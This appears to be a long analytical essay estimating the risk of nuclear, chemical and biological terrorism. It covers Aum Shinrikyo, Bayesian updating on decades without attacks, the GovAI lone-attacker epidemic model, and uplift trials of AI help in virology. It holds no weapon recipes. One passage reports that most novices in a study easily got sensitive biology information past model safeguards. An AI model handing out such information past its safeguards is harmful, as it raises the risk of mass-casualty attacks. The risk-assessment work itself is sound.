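Aum Shinrikyo is the closest example of what a rich and determined group could do without interference. Police paid it little attention before March 1995, yet its biological weapons failed for years. Its nuclear programme didn't get very far either, according to CSIS, although the cult had money and a large Russian following in the early 1990s, when Russian nuclear material was at its least secure. This suggests that getting a bomb was hard even when the material was poorly guarded, but Aum is only one group.

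With Aum's chemical weapons, however, the police raid may well have prevented further deaths, perhaps many. The cult's main sarin plant was out of action by then, but the cult had already killed people with sarin twice. Aum had also been under some pressure earlier, since it wrongly expected a raid in 1990.

Islamic State ran the police in its territory, so it didn't need to hide from them. It had plenty of money and, by CTC Sentinel's count, about 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world, but its chemical weapons remained poor. This is good evidence that policing alone doesn't explain the absence of a mass-casualty chemical attack. It is weaker evidence of what the group could have done in peacetime.

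Islamic State is an even poorer test of nuclear security, because it seems to have barely tried to get nuclear material. In 2016, Bunn and colleagues found no public evidence of a serious nuclear effort, although the group reportedly spent more than a year trying to buy the mythical "red mercury". But its rise shows how quickly a new danger can appear. Bunn notes that American intelligence agencies left it out of their annual threat assessment in January 2014, months before it seized much of Iraq and Syria.

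### Difficulty and disruption together

Bunn and colleagues suggest thinking of the danger as

Threat = (Intentions × Capabilities) − Mitigating Actions.

Much prevention works by reducing what a group is capable of, so it isn't just something to subtract at the end of an estimate. People who are hiding from the police can't easily recruit specialists, order equipment or repeat a failed experiment, and they may have to move and start again. The terrorists Ackerman and Jacome cite as having mastered hard engineering had a safe place to work and plenty of time.

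A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a group completes its weapon at an average rate of s per year, police break up such groups at a rate of d per year, and nothing else ends the work. The chance that the group finishes first is

s / (s + d).

If d is 0.5, police take two years on average. An easy attack that takes about ten weeks to prepare has an s of 5, and its chance of success is 5/5.5, or 91 percent. A weapon that would take 20 years on average has an s of 0.05, and its chance is 0.05/0.55, or 9 percent. If hiding also doubles the time the work takes, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

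The same police work therefore stops few simple attacks and nearly all of the very difficult ones. In this example, the hard-to-make weapon fails because the group needs a long time to make it and the police stop the group first. Difficulty and policing cause the failure together, so the credit can't be split into shares that add up to 100 percent.

The case that prevention stopped attacks is strongest for nuclear weapons. A terrorist group can't realistically make its own bomb material, so governments can do a great deal by guarding or emptying the limited number of sites that hold it, and they have done much of this. The case is still only moderately strong, because no group is known to have come close to getting enough material even when security was poor.

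Governments can't lock up every dangerous industrial chemical, so to prevent chemical attacks they depend mostly on finding the people involved. The raid on Aum is the best example of this working, but it came only after the subway attack. The long list of thefts of radioactive material suggests that the absence of dirty bomb attacks is due more to terrorists' lack of interest than to good security.

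The evidence that prevention stopped attacks is weaker for biological weapons. Aum and al-Qaeda's first anthrax scientist both failed without police intervention, although the invasion of Afghanistan did stop the scientist's successor. Laboratory security also didn't prevent the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right about who sent them. If biological work became much easier, governments could rarely stop a group by guarding the materials, whereas a group that learned how to build a nuclear bomb would still have to get the nuclear material.

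## How much a quiet record should change the estimate

Whatever kept the years since 2004 quiet, anyone who put the risk of nuclear terrorism high in that year should now put it lower. The standard way to work out how much lower is Bayesian updating. It starts with how plausible each possible level of risk seemed beforehand, asks how likely each one made the events that followed, and shifts belief towards the levels that made them more likely. In terms of odds,

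new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true).

### Two hypotheses and 22 quiet years

Suppose the yearly chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion is either 6.7 percent, which is an even chance per decade and close to Allison's forecast, or 0.1 percent, the lowest estimate that Bunn cited. The chance of 22 years without an explosion is

0.933^22 = 0.22 at the high rate, and

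0.999^22 = 0.98 at the low rate.

Someone who thought the two rates equally plausible in 2004 should now give the high rate a probability of

0.22 / (0.22 + 0.98) = 0.18,

and the low rate the other 82 percent. This person's average estimate falls from 3.4 percent a year to 1.3 percent. The quiet years before 2004 don't count here, because Allison already knew about them when he chose his number.

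People who started with other odds will reach different estimates. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the high rate should still be 67 percent sure, and someone who gave it 10 percent should now give it about 2 percent.

The evidence is weaker against Bunn's worked example, which implied 3.4 percent a year. At that rate the chance of 22 quiet years is 47 percent, so even odds between 3.4 percent and 0.1 percent shift only to 32 to 68. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates. It uses 22 years for all of them, although Bunn, Garwin and Lewis wrote two or three years after Allison and Perry.

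| Yearly rate | Chance of 22 quiet years | Probability left after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Garwin) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10.9% (Perry) | 8% | 7% |
| 6.7% (close to Allison) | 22% | 18% |
| 3.4% (Bunn) | 47% | 32% |
| 2% (Lewis) | 64% | 40% |
| 1% | 80% | 45% |

So the record is strong evidence against Garwin's estimate, fairly strong evidence against Perry's and moderate evidence against Allison's. It is very little evidence against estimates below about 2 percent.

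A single attack would outweigh the quiet record. An explosion next year would be 67 times as likely at an annual rate of 6.7 percent as at 0.1 percent, so the probability of the higher rate would rise from 18 to 94 percent.

### What zero attacks can rule out

Another common approach is to ask which rates the record excludes. The 95 percent upper bound is the highest yearly rate at which a run of quiet years this long would still happen at least 5 percent of the time. For 25 years without an attack,

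(1 − r)^25 = 0.05, so r = 0.113, or about 11 percent a year.

Doctors face the same problem when an operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons divide three by the number of patients. This shortcut is meant for more than 30 patients, but dividing three by 25 years gives 12 percent, which is still close to the exact answer.

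A bound of 11 percent is very loose. It rules out Garwin's 20 percent but not Perry's 10.9 percent or the lower figures from Allison and Bunn. It also allows 0.1 percent, so it is no reason to prefer any of those three figures to that one.

Using the upper bound as an estimate is also a mistake, especially when adding up several risks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overestimate grows as more risks are added. Suppose that none of four kinds of attack has happened in 25 years. If each kind is assigned its upper bound of 11 percent a year, and the four are independent, the chance of at least one attack in any given year is 38 percent. But because there was no attack of any kind in those 25 years, the upper bound for all four together is still 11 percent.

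The record is even less useful for telling small risks apart. The chance of 25 quiet years is 78 percent if the yearly rate is 1 percent and 98 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would move only to 44 percent for the higher rate and 56 percent for the lower. It would take about 330 quiet years to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, so counting years won't settle which rate is right, though a tenfold difference in risk matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

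### Why the starting estimate matters so much

The yearly rate could be any number, not just one of two, and a gamma-Poisson model allows for this. The Poisson part gives the chance of each possible number of attacks at a given rate. The gamma part, called the prior, is a curve that describes how plausible each rate seemed before the evidence came in.

A convenient way to think of the prior is as an imaginary record of a attacks in b years. The starting estimate is then a/b. After k real attacks in T real years, the new estimate is

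(a + k) / (b + T).

After 22 years with no attacks, this becomes a / (b + 22). The table shows three analysts who all start at 6.7 percent a year but differ in how sure they are.

| Prior, as an imaginary record | Estimate before | Estimate after 22 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 attacks in 1.5 years (very unsure) | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 1 attack in 15 years | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 attacks in 150 years (very sure) | 6.7% | 5.8% |

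All three have updated correctly, yet the first has almost abandoned the original estimate and the third has barely changed it. So a forecaster who says only "51 percent" hasn't given enough information to determine how far the forecast should fall. High certainty in an estimate also needs its own justification. Nobody in 2004 had anything like 150 years of relevant experience with nuclear terrorism, so it is hard to see how an analyst could have justified the third prior.

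It would be convenient if there were a neutral prior that added no opinion at all. There are several candidates, but they disagree. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study by a panel of scientists who advise the US government, mentions two of them. Laplace's adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the data, and Jeffreys's adds half a case. After 22 quiet years, the chance of an attack in the next year is

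1/24 = 4.2 percent with Laplace's prior, and

0.5/23 = 2.2 percent with Jeffreys's.

One answer is almost twice the other only because their priors differ by half an imaginary attack. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point about supposedly uninformative priors, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". An analyst should put everything known about the subject into the prior, rather than pretend to know nothing or choose a deliberately cautious figure.

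For nuclear terrorism, that means including what physicists think about building a bomb, how rarely anyone has seized enough material for one, and how few groups have tried. Downes and Hobbs point out that this kind of probability has to be internally consistent and obey the laws of probability. Reasonable analysts can follow those rules and still disagree, but each must lower their estimate as quiet years pass.

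### The revised Lugar estimates

Booker and colleagues applied this method to Lugar's survey. They fitted a curve to the experts' answers about a nuclear attack, used it as the prior, and updated it on the fact that no attack had happened. The average ten-year estimate fell from 29.2 to 23.2 percent, and the five-year estimate from 16.4 to 12.8 percent. They offered these figures only as an illustration, because they thought the survey was too weak to support a serious prior.

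That seems a small change after so many quiet years, but a quiet decade is only one observation when the question is about decades. The experts' average of 29.2 percent already implied a 71 percent chance that nothing would happen. The size of the revision is what one would expect if the prior counted for nearly four decades of evidence and the data for one:

0.292 × 3.87 / (3.87 + 1) = 0.232.

The 3.87 is worked backwards from the published result. On the same assumption, a second quiet decade would lower the estimate to about 19 percent. Two decades had passed since the survey by early 2025, so about 19 percent is the fairer figure to quote now.

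Much of the revision probably comes from the most extreme answers. Four experts had said 100 percent, and the first quiet decade proved them wrong. Dropping their answers lowers the average from 29.2 to 25.4 percent. Someone who had said 10 percent has very little reason to change that estimate.

### Near misses and failed attempts

All these calculations count a quiet year as a zero, whether nobody tried anything or a catastrophe almost happened. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies the risk of nuclear war, compares each year without such a war to a coin that lands on tails. His chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* argues that it matters whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge first. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, so 1962 was a year when the coin teetered.

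His other example is Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crash until July 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's failures had pierced a fuel tank. In the fatal accident a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened repeatedly before, so anyone counting them, rather than only deaths, would have had good reason to worry.

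The Tokyo subway attack is the nearest equivalent for WMD terrorism. If it had a one-in-ten chance of killing thousands of people, it would count as a tenth of a mass killing in about 35 years, or roughly 0.3 percent a year from that one case. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but counting the attack as zero amounts to guessing that it had no chance of killing that many.

Looking at earlier steps toward an attack can also make the record more reassuring. In Bunn's model, the chance that 20 years would pass without terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon or the material for one was only about 7 percent, and no such acquisition is publicly known. Under the rival rate of 0.1 percent a year, with the same chances of success once a group has the material, the chance of 20 years without an acquisition is about 93 percent. Someone who started with even odds between the two would therefore now give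 Bunn's figures a 7 percent chance of being right, compared with 34 percent if they counted only the absence of explosions over the same 20 years.

This depends on successful acquisitions becoming known. If half of them would stay secret, Bunn's figures give a probability of about 23 percent. Even then, the absence of known acquisitions is stronger evidence than the absence of explosions. This also shows why the National Academies treat past attempts as useful data despite having no cases of nuclear terrorism to study.

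### When the danger changes

Risk varies over time, so a constant yearly rate is a convenient simplification. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk of nuclear war over 66 years, although it made up only 0.13 percent of that time. He still uses a constant rate to estimate future risk because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

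Terrorism is probably bunched in a similar way. The National Academies note that a group's capabilities can change rapidly if it acquires nuclear material or suddenly gains influence. Islamic State suddenly gained influence in 2014. Some of the quiet years since 2004 are therefore much better evidence about the danger than others. Years in which no capable group was trying are weak evidence about what would happen if one tried.

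One rough way to allow for change is to give older years less weight. If a year's weight halves every ten years, the 22 quiet years count for only about 11, and the probability that the high rate of 6.7 percent is correct is 32 percent instead of 18. The record can never count for more than about 14 years, however long the quiet lasts. The 95 percent upper bound therefore can't fall below about 19 percent a year, so an analyst who thinks the world changes that fast can't claim that a long quiet record proves the danger is small.

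Ten years is an arbitrary choice, and some parts of the danger change more slowly than others. Old evidence about how hard it is to build a nuclear bomb keeps most of its value because the physics hasn't changed since 2004, but old evidence about which groups want one loses most of its value. It makes more sense to discount each kind of evidence by how much its subject has changed than to discount all of it at the same rate.

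### The JASON panel on rare events

The US Defense Department asked the JASON panel whether scientific models could anticipate WMD terrorism. The panel found no credible method of doing so. It thought that nobody can validate a model of an event that has never happened, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model. It also rejected the argument that the threat's urgency justified lower scientific standards.

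The panel saw one partial solution, which is to study small events and extrapolate to large ones. Seismologists do this with earthquakes. They can't predict a particular earthquake, but they know that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up the magnitude scale, and engineers can use such patterns when setting building standards.

Deaths in terrorist attacks follow a similar pattern. JASON used a study by Aaron Clauset and colleagues of attacks from 1968 to 2006, in which attacks at least ten times as deadly were about 24 times as rare. At about 2,400 deadly attacks per decade, the expected number that would each kill at least 2,749 people, the New York toll on 11 September 2001, is

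2,400 × 0.0000282 = 0.068,

which gives a chance of about 7 percent per decade. By the same method, the chance of at least one such attack between 1968 and 2006 was 23 percent. JASON therefore disagreed with the writer Nassim Taleb, who had used the September attacks as an example of an event that nobody could have foreseen. The panel thought that an attack on that scale was foreseeable, though its date and method were not.

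The 7 percent figure covers terrorism of every kind, and JASON acknowledged its limits. The calculation assumes that the number of attacks stays constant and that the largest attacks have the same causes as the small ones. Bombs, guns and knives each produce a different pattern, and the overall curve combines them. A nuclear explosion would add a kind of attack that isn't in the data, so the curve could badly underestimate its probability. This is a serious objection to using the low death toll from past CBRN attacks as a forecast, since even a hundred crude chlorine bombs are little evidence about the chance of a nuclear one.

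For biological weapons, JASON suggested collecting data on hoaxes, threats, purchases of restricted materials and failed attempts, then checking whether these rise and fall with actual attacks. That is a good idea, but the data would be messy. The panel warned that groups may hide or exaggerate their activities, as Saddam Hussein's government did. A wave of hoaxes could also reflect news coverage rather than anyone's ability to make a weapon.

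### Rare losses and the expected toll

GovAI estimated in 2025 that the chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic was 0.15 percent a year, before any help from more capable AI. At that rate, the chance of 22 years without such an epidemic is 97 percent, so the quiet record gives almost no reason to revise the estimate. Despite the low probability, the estimate amounts to about 2,000 expected deaths a year, nearly four times the 546 deaths that Binder counted in all CBRN attacks over 35 years.

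Most years would have no deaths from such an epidemic and a rare year would have millions, so an average over the quiet years would miss nearly all of the expected loss. But this doesn't make the estimate of 2,000 reliable. GovAI's own 90 percent range ran from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, and a quiet record can't narrow it much. People who expect a vast but rare loss need other evidence for their probability, because a quiet record is consistent with almost any probability that is small enough.

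### Learning about the world and about the forecasters

The same quiet years are also evidence about how reliable the forecasters were, which is a separate question from how dangerous the world is. The answer can carry over to other subjects.

Suppose half of the people who say "50 percent" are well calibrated, so that the events they describe happen half the time, and the other half exaggerate, so that the true chance is 5 percent. A new forecast of 50 percent from one of them then deserves to count as 27.5 percent. If the same person has already made three such forecasts on independent subjects and all three missed, the chance that this forecaster is well calibrated falls from 50 to 13 percent:

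0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.95³) = 0.127.

The next forecast of "50 percent" should count as only about 11 percent, even if it concerns something completely new. Three decades without nuclear terrorism would not by themselves justify that reduction, because the forecasts for those decades could all reflect one mistake about nuclear terrorism. Allison's forecasts of 1995, 2004 and 2017 cover separate periods, but they share a subject and much of their reasoning. The Lugar experts' overestimates of how many countries would get nuclear weapons are more useful for judging forecasts on new subjects, because they concern something other than terrorism.

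The quiet since 2005 is good evidence against the experts who gave the highest five-year estimates, provided they expected the danger to last, but weak evidence against those near the middle. Booker and colleagues calculate that if the chance of an attack in five years were 55 percent, four such periods in a row would pass without one only 4 percent of the time. At 15 percent, that would happen about half the time.

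If a forecaster exaggerates, that is a reason to give their estimate less weight but not to replace it with zero, because the danger may be real for reasons they never gave. If the danger later changes, the years without the predicted attack are weaker evidence about its current size, but they can still be evidence about the reliability of forecasters who use the same methods.

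## How AI test results are turned into a probability of attack

AI could make the scarcity of past WMD attacks a poor guide to the future by helping people do what Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda could not. Developers look for signs of this with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do or help a person do. To turn a test score into a probability of attack, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them would succeed, and how many the authorities would stop first.

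### What the tests measure

The cheapest tests are written questions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that leading models were already getting near-perfect scores on quizzes about hazardous biological knowledge in 2023. In spring 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, introduced the harder Virology Capabilities Test, in which test-takers must work out what went wrong in an experiment. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on it.

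A model that answers such questions well may still be little use to a beginner, who doesn't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Some researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. They give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, and compare the results.

Even a perfect uplift trial does not measure motive, and hardly any of the nearly 10,000 people who earn PhDs in biology and biomedicine in the United States each year turn to terrorism. In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", according to Transformer.

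### The GovAI model

Luca Righetti's 2025 GovAI model is one of the few public attempts to fill this gap. It covers one scenario, in which one to five people acting on their own make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out larger groups, such as Aum, and non-contagious agents, such as anthrax, so it doesn't estimate the total risk of biological terrorism.

The model multiplies six numbers:

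- A, the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- L, the share who could make the virus in a well-equipped laboratory
- O, the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police
- R, the chance that such a person tries in a given year
- E, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- D, the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates these for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, for people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and for everyone else who could afford the attempt. Righetti then supposes that a future AI system passes two tests. In the first, a trial, the system enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus. In the second, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

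The table shows the inputs, with an arrow where Righetti changes one for the AI scenario. The last row multiplies them out.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would overcome other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
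| E: attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

For the biology PhDs before any help from new AI, the calculation is

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.0000003 × 0.20 = 0.0012, or about 0.12 percent a year.

Adding the three groups gives a baseline of about 0.16 percent a year, rising to 1.1 percent with AI. GovAI's published figures, 0.15 and 1.05 percent, differ slightly because they come from 100,000 simulations in which every input varied. The 90 percent ranges are wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent for the baseline and from 0.15 to 12.75 percent with AI.

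Righetti expects an epidemic, if one starts, to kill about 2.5 million people. Multiplying the table's results by that number gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it. GovAI's published estimates are 2,000 and 14,000. These are the middle results of its simulations, which probably give less weight to rare, enormous epidemics than an average would.

GovAI's summary tables mislabel O as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The body of the report defines O as a success rate and gives biology PhDs the highest figure because they would attract less suspicion. The report's calculation also uses O as a success rate, multiplying 33,000 capable PhDs by 65 percent to get about 22,000 who could carry out an attack. Someone who followed the label would get almost the same baseline, 0.18 percent, but would get 2.7 percent with AI instead of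 1.1 percent.

The report also gives three different values of O for science graduates: 50 percent in the text, 33 percent in one summary table and 26 percent in the detailed tables. If O is 50 percent for everyone without a biology PhD, the AI scenario comes to about 2 percent a year.

### How much of the increase comes from the tests

Only about a third of the rise from 0.16 to 1.1 percent comes directly from the laboratory result that defines the scenario. Increasing the share of science graduates who can make the virus from 1 to 11 percent would alone raise the yearly risk to 0.47 percent. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups with laboratory work, and that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try once they heard that success was more likely. This doubling of attempts accounts for almost half of the rise, and capability evaluations don't measure it.

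The second test, on attack plans, doesn't change the result. Righetti had already raised O for science graduates, on the grounds that anyone able to make a virus must be unusually capable. With AI, less capable people would also reach that stage, and the model assumes that this cancels out the help they get with planning.

The rate of attempts comes from history and a lot of judgement. Righetti's case studies suggested that about two science graduates in 30 years might have tried to start an epidemic if they could, or about 0.01 per million people per year. For comparison, the rate of known plots against American presidents is about 0.1. The report uses 0.03, which lies between the two. It gives biology PhDs a rate ten times higher, partly because people who know the subject are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. The FBI's case against Bruce Ivins fits this,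 but it is only one case. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, so if they were no more likely to try than science graduates, the baseline would fall to about 0.05 percent.

These rates look high next to the public record. If they held for everyone in the three groups, between two and three people a year would spend at least a month working on an epidemic weapon. GovAI counts only 13 relevant cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Both figures could be right, because the rates in the model only have to hold for people who could succeed, and some attempts never become public. Still, the gap suggests the rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

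The other inputs vary in quality. The number of people comes from data on degrees and wealth, and the death toll is based on natural epidemics since 1600. The 20 percent chance that an attack starts an epidemic rests largely on private conversations with experts. When Righetti wrote, no public trial had measured how well beginners do in a laboratory, so L came from expert forecasts and rough comparisons with other skilled work. Uplift trials can improve the estimate of L more than that of any other input.

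Persistence also affects L. Righetti assumes that about a third of those willing to spend a month on such a project would continue for three months, and 8 percent for a year. On that assumption, an AI model that helps only people who continue for a year would add little risk.

### What other forecasters think

Six specialists, including Gary Ackerman, and five superforecasters reviewed the GovAI model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1 percent a year, rising to 0.6 percent with AI. The specialists alone went from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, a threefold increase, compared with Righetti's sevenfold increase. They expected AI to raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas Righetti expected almost a million. The reviewers read Righetti's reasoning first, which probably pulled their estimates closer to Righetti's. Even so, some of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

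In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They did not show the respondents the model. Like Lugar's 2005 survey, theirs relied on expert judgement, but they also asked how the estimates would change if AI reached particular abilities.

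| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza would be an extraordinary change, yet it raised the estimate less than a good score on a written test did. The experts probably found it hard to say how much a score should matter, though another possible explanation is that a high score points to other dangerous abilities.

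The condition about the virology test was soon met. Most participants had not expected this before 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. If the survey answers are taken literally, the median expert should then have raised the estimate to 1.5 percent. Later that year, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters almost the same question, and the median was still 0.3 percent. The two panels weren't identical, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, but it is a reason to be careful about quoting 1.5 percent as a current estimate now that the condition has been met.

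The estimate with safeguards also assumes that developers will make their models resist attempts to get around the safeguards, and that the law will require DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. These things may not happen, and Transformer reported that US law didn't require such checks in early 2026.

### Trials of uplift

In early trials, people planned an attack on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in how workable the plans were with and without AI.

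*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., February 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on making a virus, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

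Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence and estimated that AI made success on the core tasks about 1.3 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.7 to 2.35. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

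The pooled estimate makes little difference in the GovAI model. If AI makes everyone without a biology PhD 1.3 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and nothing else changes, the yearly risk rises from 0.16 to 0.17 percent. At the top of the range it is 0.21 percent, still far below 1 percent. But the trial provided all the materials and split the work into separate tasks, so it left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. It also tested only novices, so it can't show how much AI would help the biology PhDs, who account for most of the baseline risk.

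Righetti helped write the trial paper as well as the survey and the model, so the three are less independent than they look. The trial could still have contradicted the other two, and it did surprise most forecasters. The median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

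The same forecasters thought that if a later trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the risk of an outbreak would roughly double. The GovAI model produces almost the same increase if the number of people who try stays constant, because novices account for only about a quarter of its baseline risk.

Novices do much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which casts doubt on any estimate that assumes safeguards work.

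One explanation for the gap is that novices lack the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also contributed. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had received correct advice and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly twice as many. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. Still, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, calls the trial a "mid-2025 snapshot", and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models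 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is a weak guide to what current models can do.

The newest trial was inconclusive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small test of whether novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with Beam than with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The test involved no laboratory work, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the comparison can't show that, because the models could both help novices equally. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

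### What developers conclude

Developers have become more worried than the laboratory trial alone would suggest. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. By 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as past a similar point. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

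In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September it classified Mythos 5.1 the same way, "with some uncertainty". The two judgements may not be strictly comparable, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for new weapons in August.

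Anthropic has responded by restricting access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has biological safeguards, while biomedical researchers who want Mythos have to apply.

None of these classifications is a probability. The definition of CB-1 covers the kind of help a model could give but not how many more people would succeed because of it. In the GovAI model, if one more in every 100 science graduates could make the virus, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16 to 0.19 percent, and if ten more could, it would rise to 0.47 percent. An AI model could meet the definition of CB-1 in either case.

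## How far the record justifies discounting AI risk estimates

Most of the old warnings of WMD terrorism overstated the danger, which is a reason to discount similar warnings about AI. But the record is better evidence of how many people want to attack than of what an AI model could teach them, so it shouldn't lower every part of an estimate equally. GovAI estimated that future AI could raise the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker to about 1 percent a year. The record supports cutting that figure to roughly a third of its value, and to no less than about an eighth.

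### The case for a large discount

Some AI warnings, like the terrorism warnings after September 2001, can lead readers to conclude that an attack will happen because one could. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that some AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Their warning, like Tenet's claim about bin Laden's biological capability, describes the present. It doesn't indicate how many people would use the help to kill.

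Warnings about terrorists using new technology have also failed to come true outside the CBRN field. In May 2009 President Obama said that acts of terror could come from "a few key strokes on the computer". Seventeen years later, nobody had confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. This case is a more independent test of such warnings than another one about al-Qaeda and anthrax would be.

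*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (CSIS, July 2026), by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, explains why terrorists are slow to try new weapons. A failed experiment can expose a network and waste scarce money. Guns and several types of bomb work well enough, and accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorists as "capable adopters" of technology rather than pioneers, and expect AI's effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They agree with a group of British security researchers that worst-case speculation, rather than demonstrated use, often shapes claims about AI and terrorism.

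Byman and Subrahmanian also point out that even Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. They worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals, who want mass death and have no supporters to lose. GovAI's scenario is about individuals and very small groups, so the caution of large organisations is a weaker reason to discount it.

AI can also make ordinary attacks deadlier. Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that terrorists are most likely to misuse AI in this way, and that AI companies focus too much on CBRN weapons. If he is right, an attacker with access to AI has one more reason to keep using guns and bombs.

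Many people already have the skills to carry out a biological attack, and almost none of them do. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". More people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, yet the anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

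This is a good argument against anyone who infers danger from ability alone, but GovAI already allows for it. Its model assumes that the 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology make

150,000 × 0.0000003 = 0.045 attempts a year,

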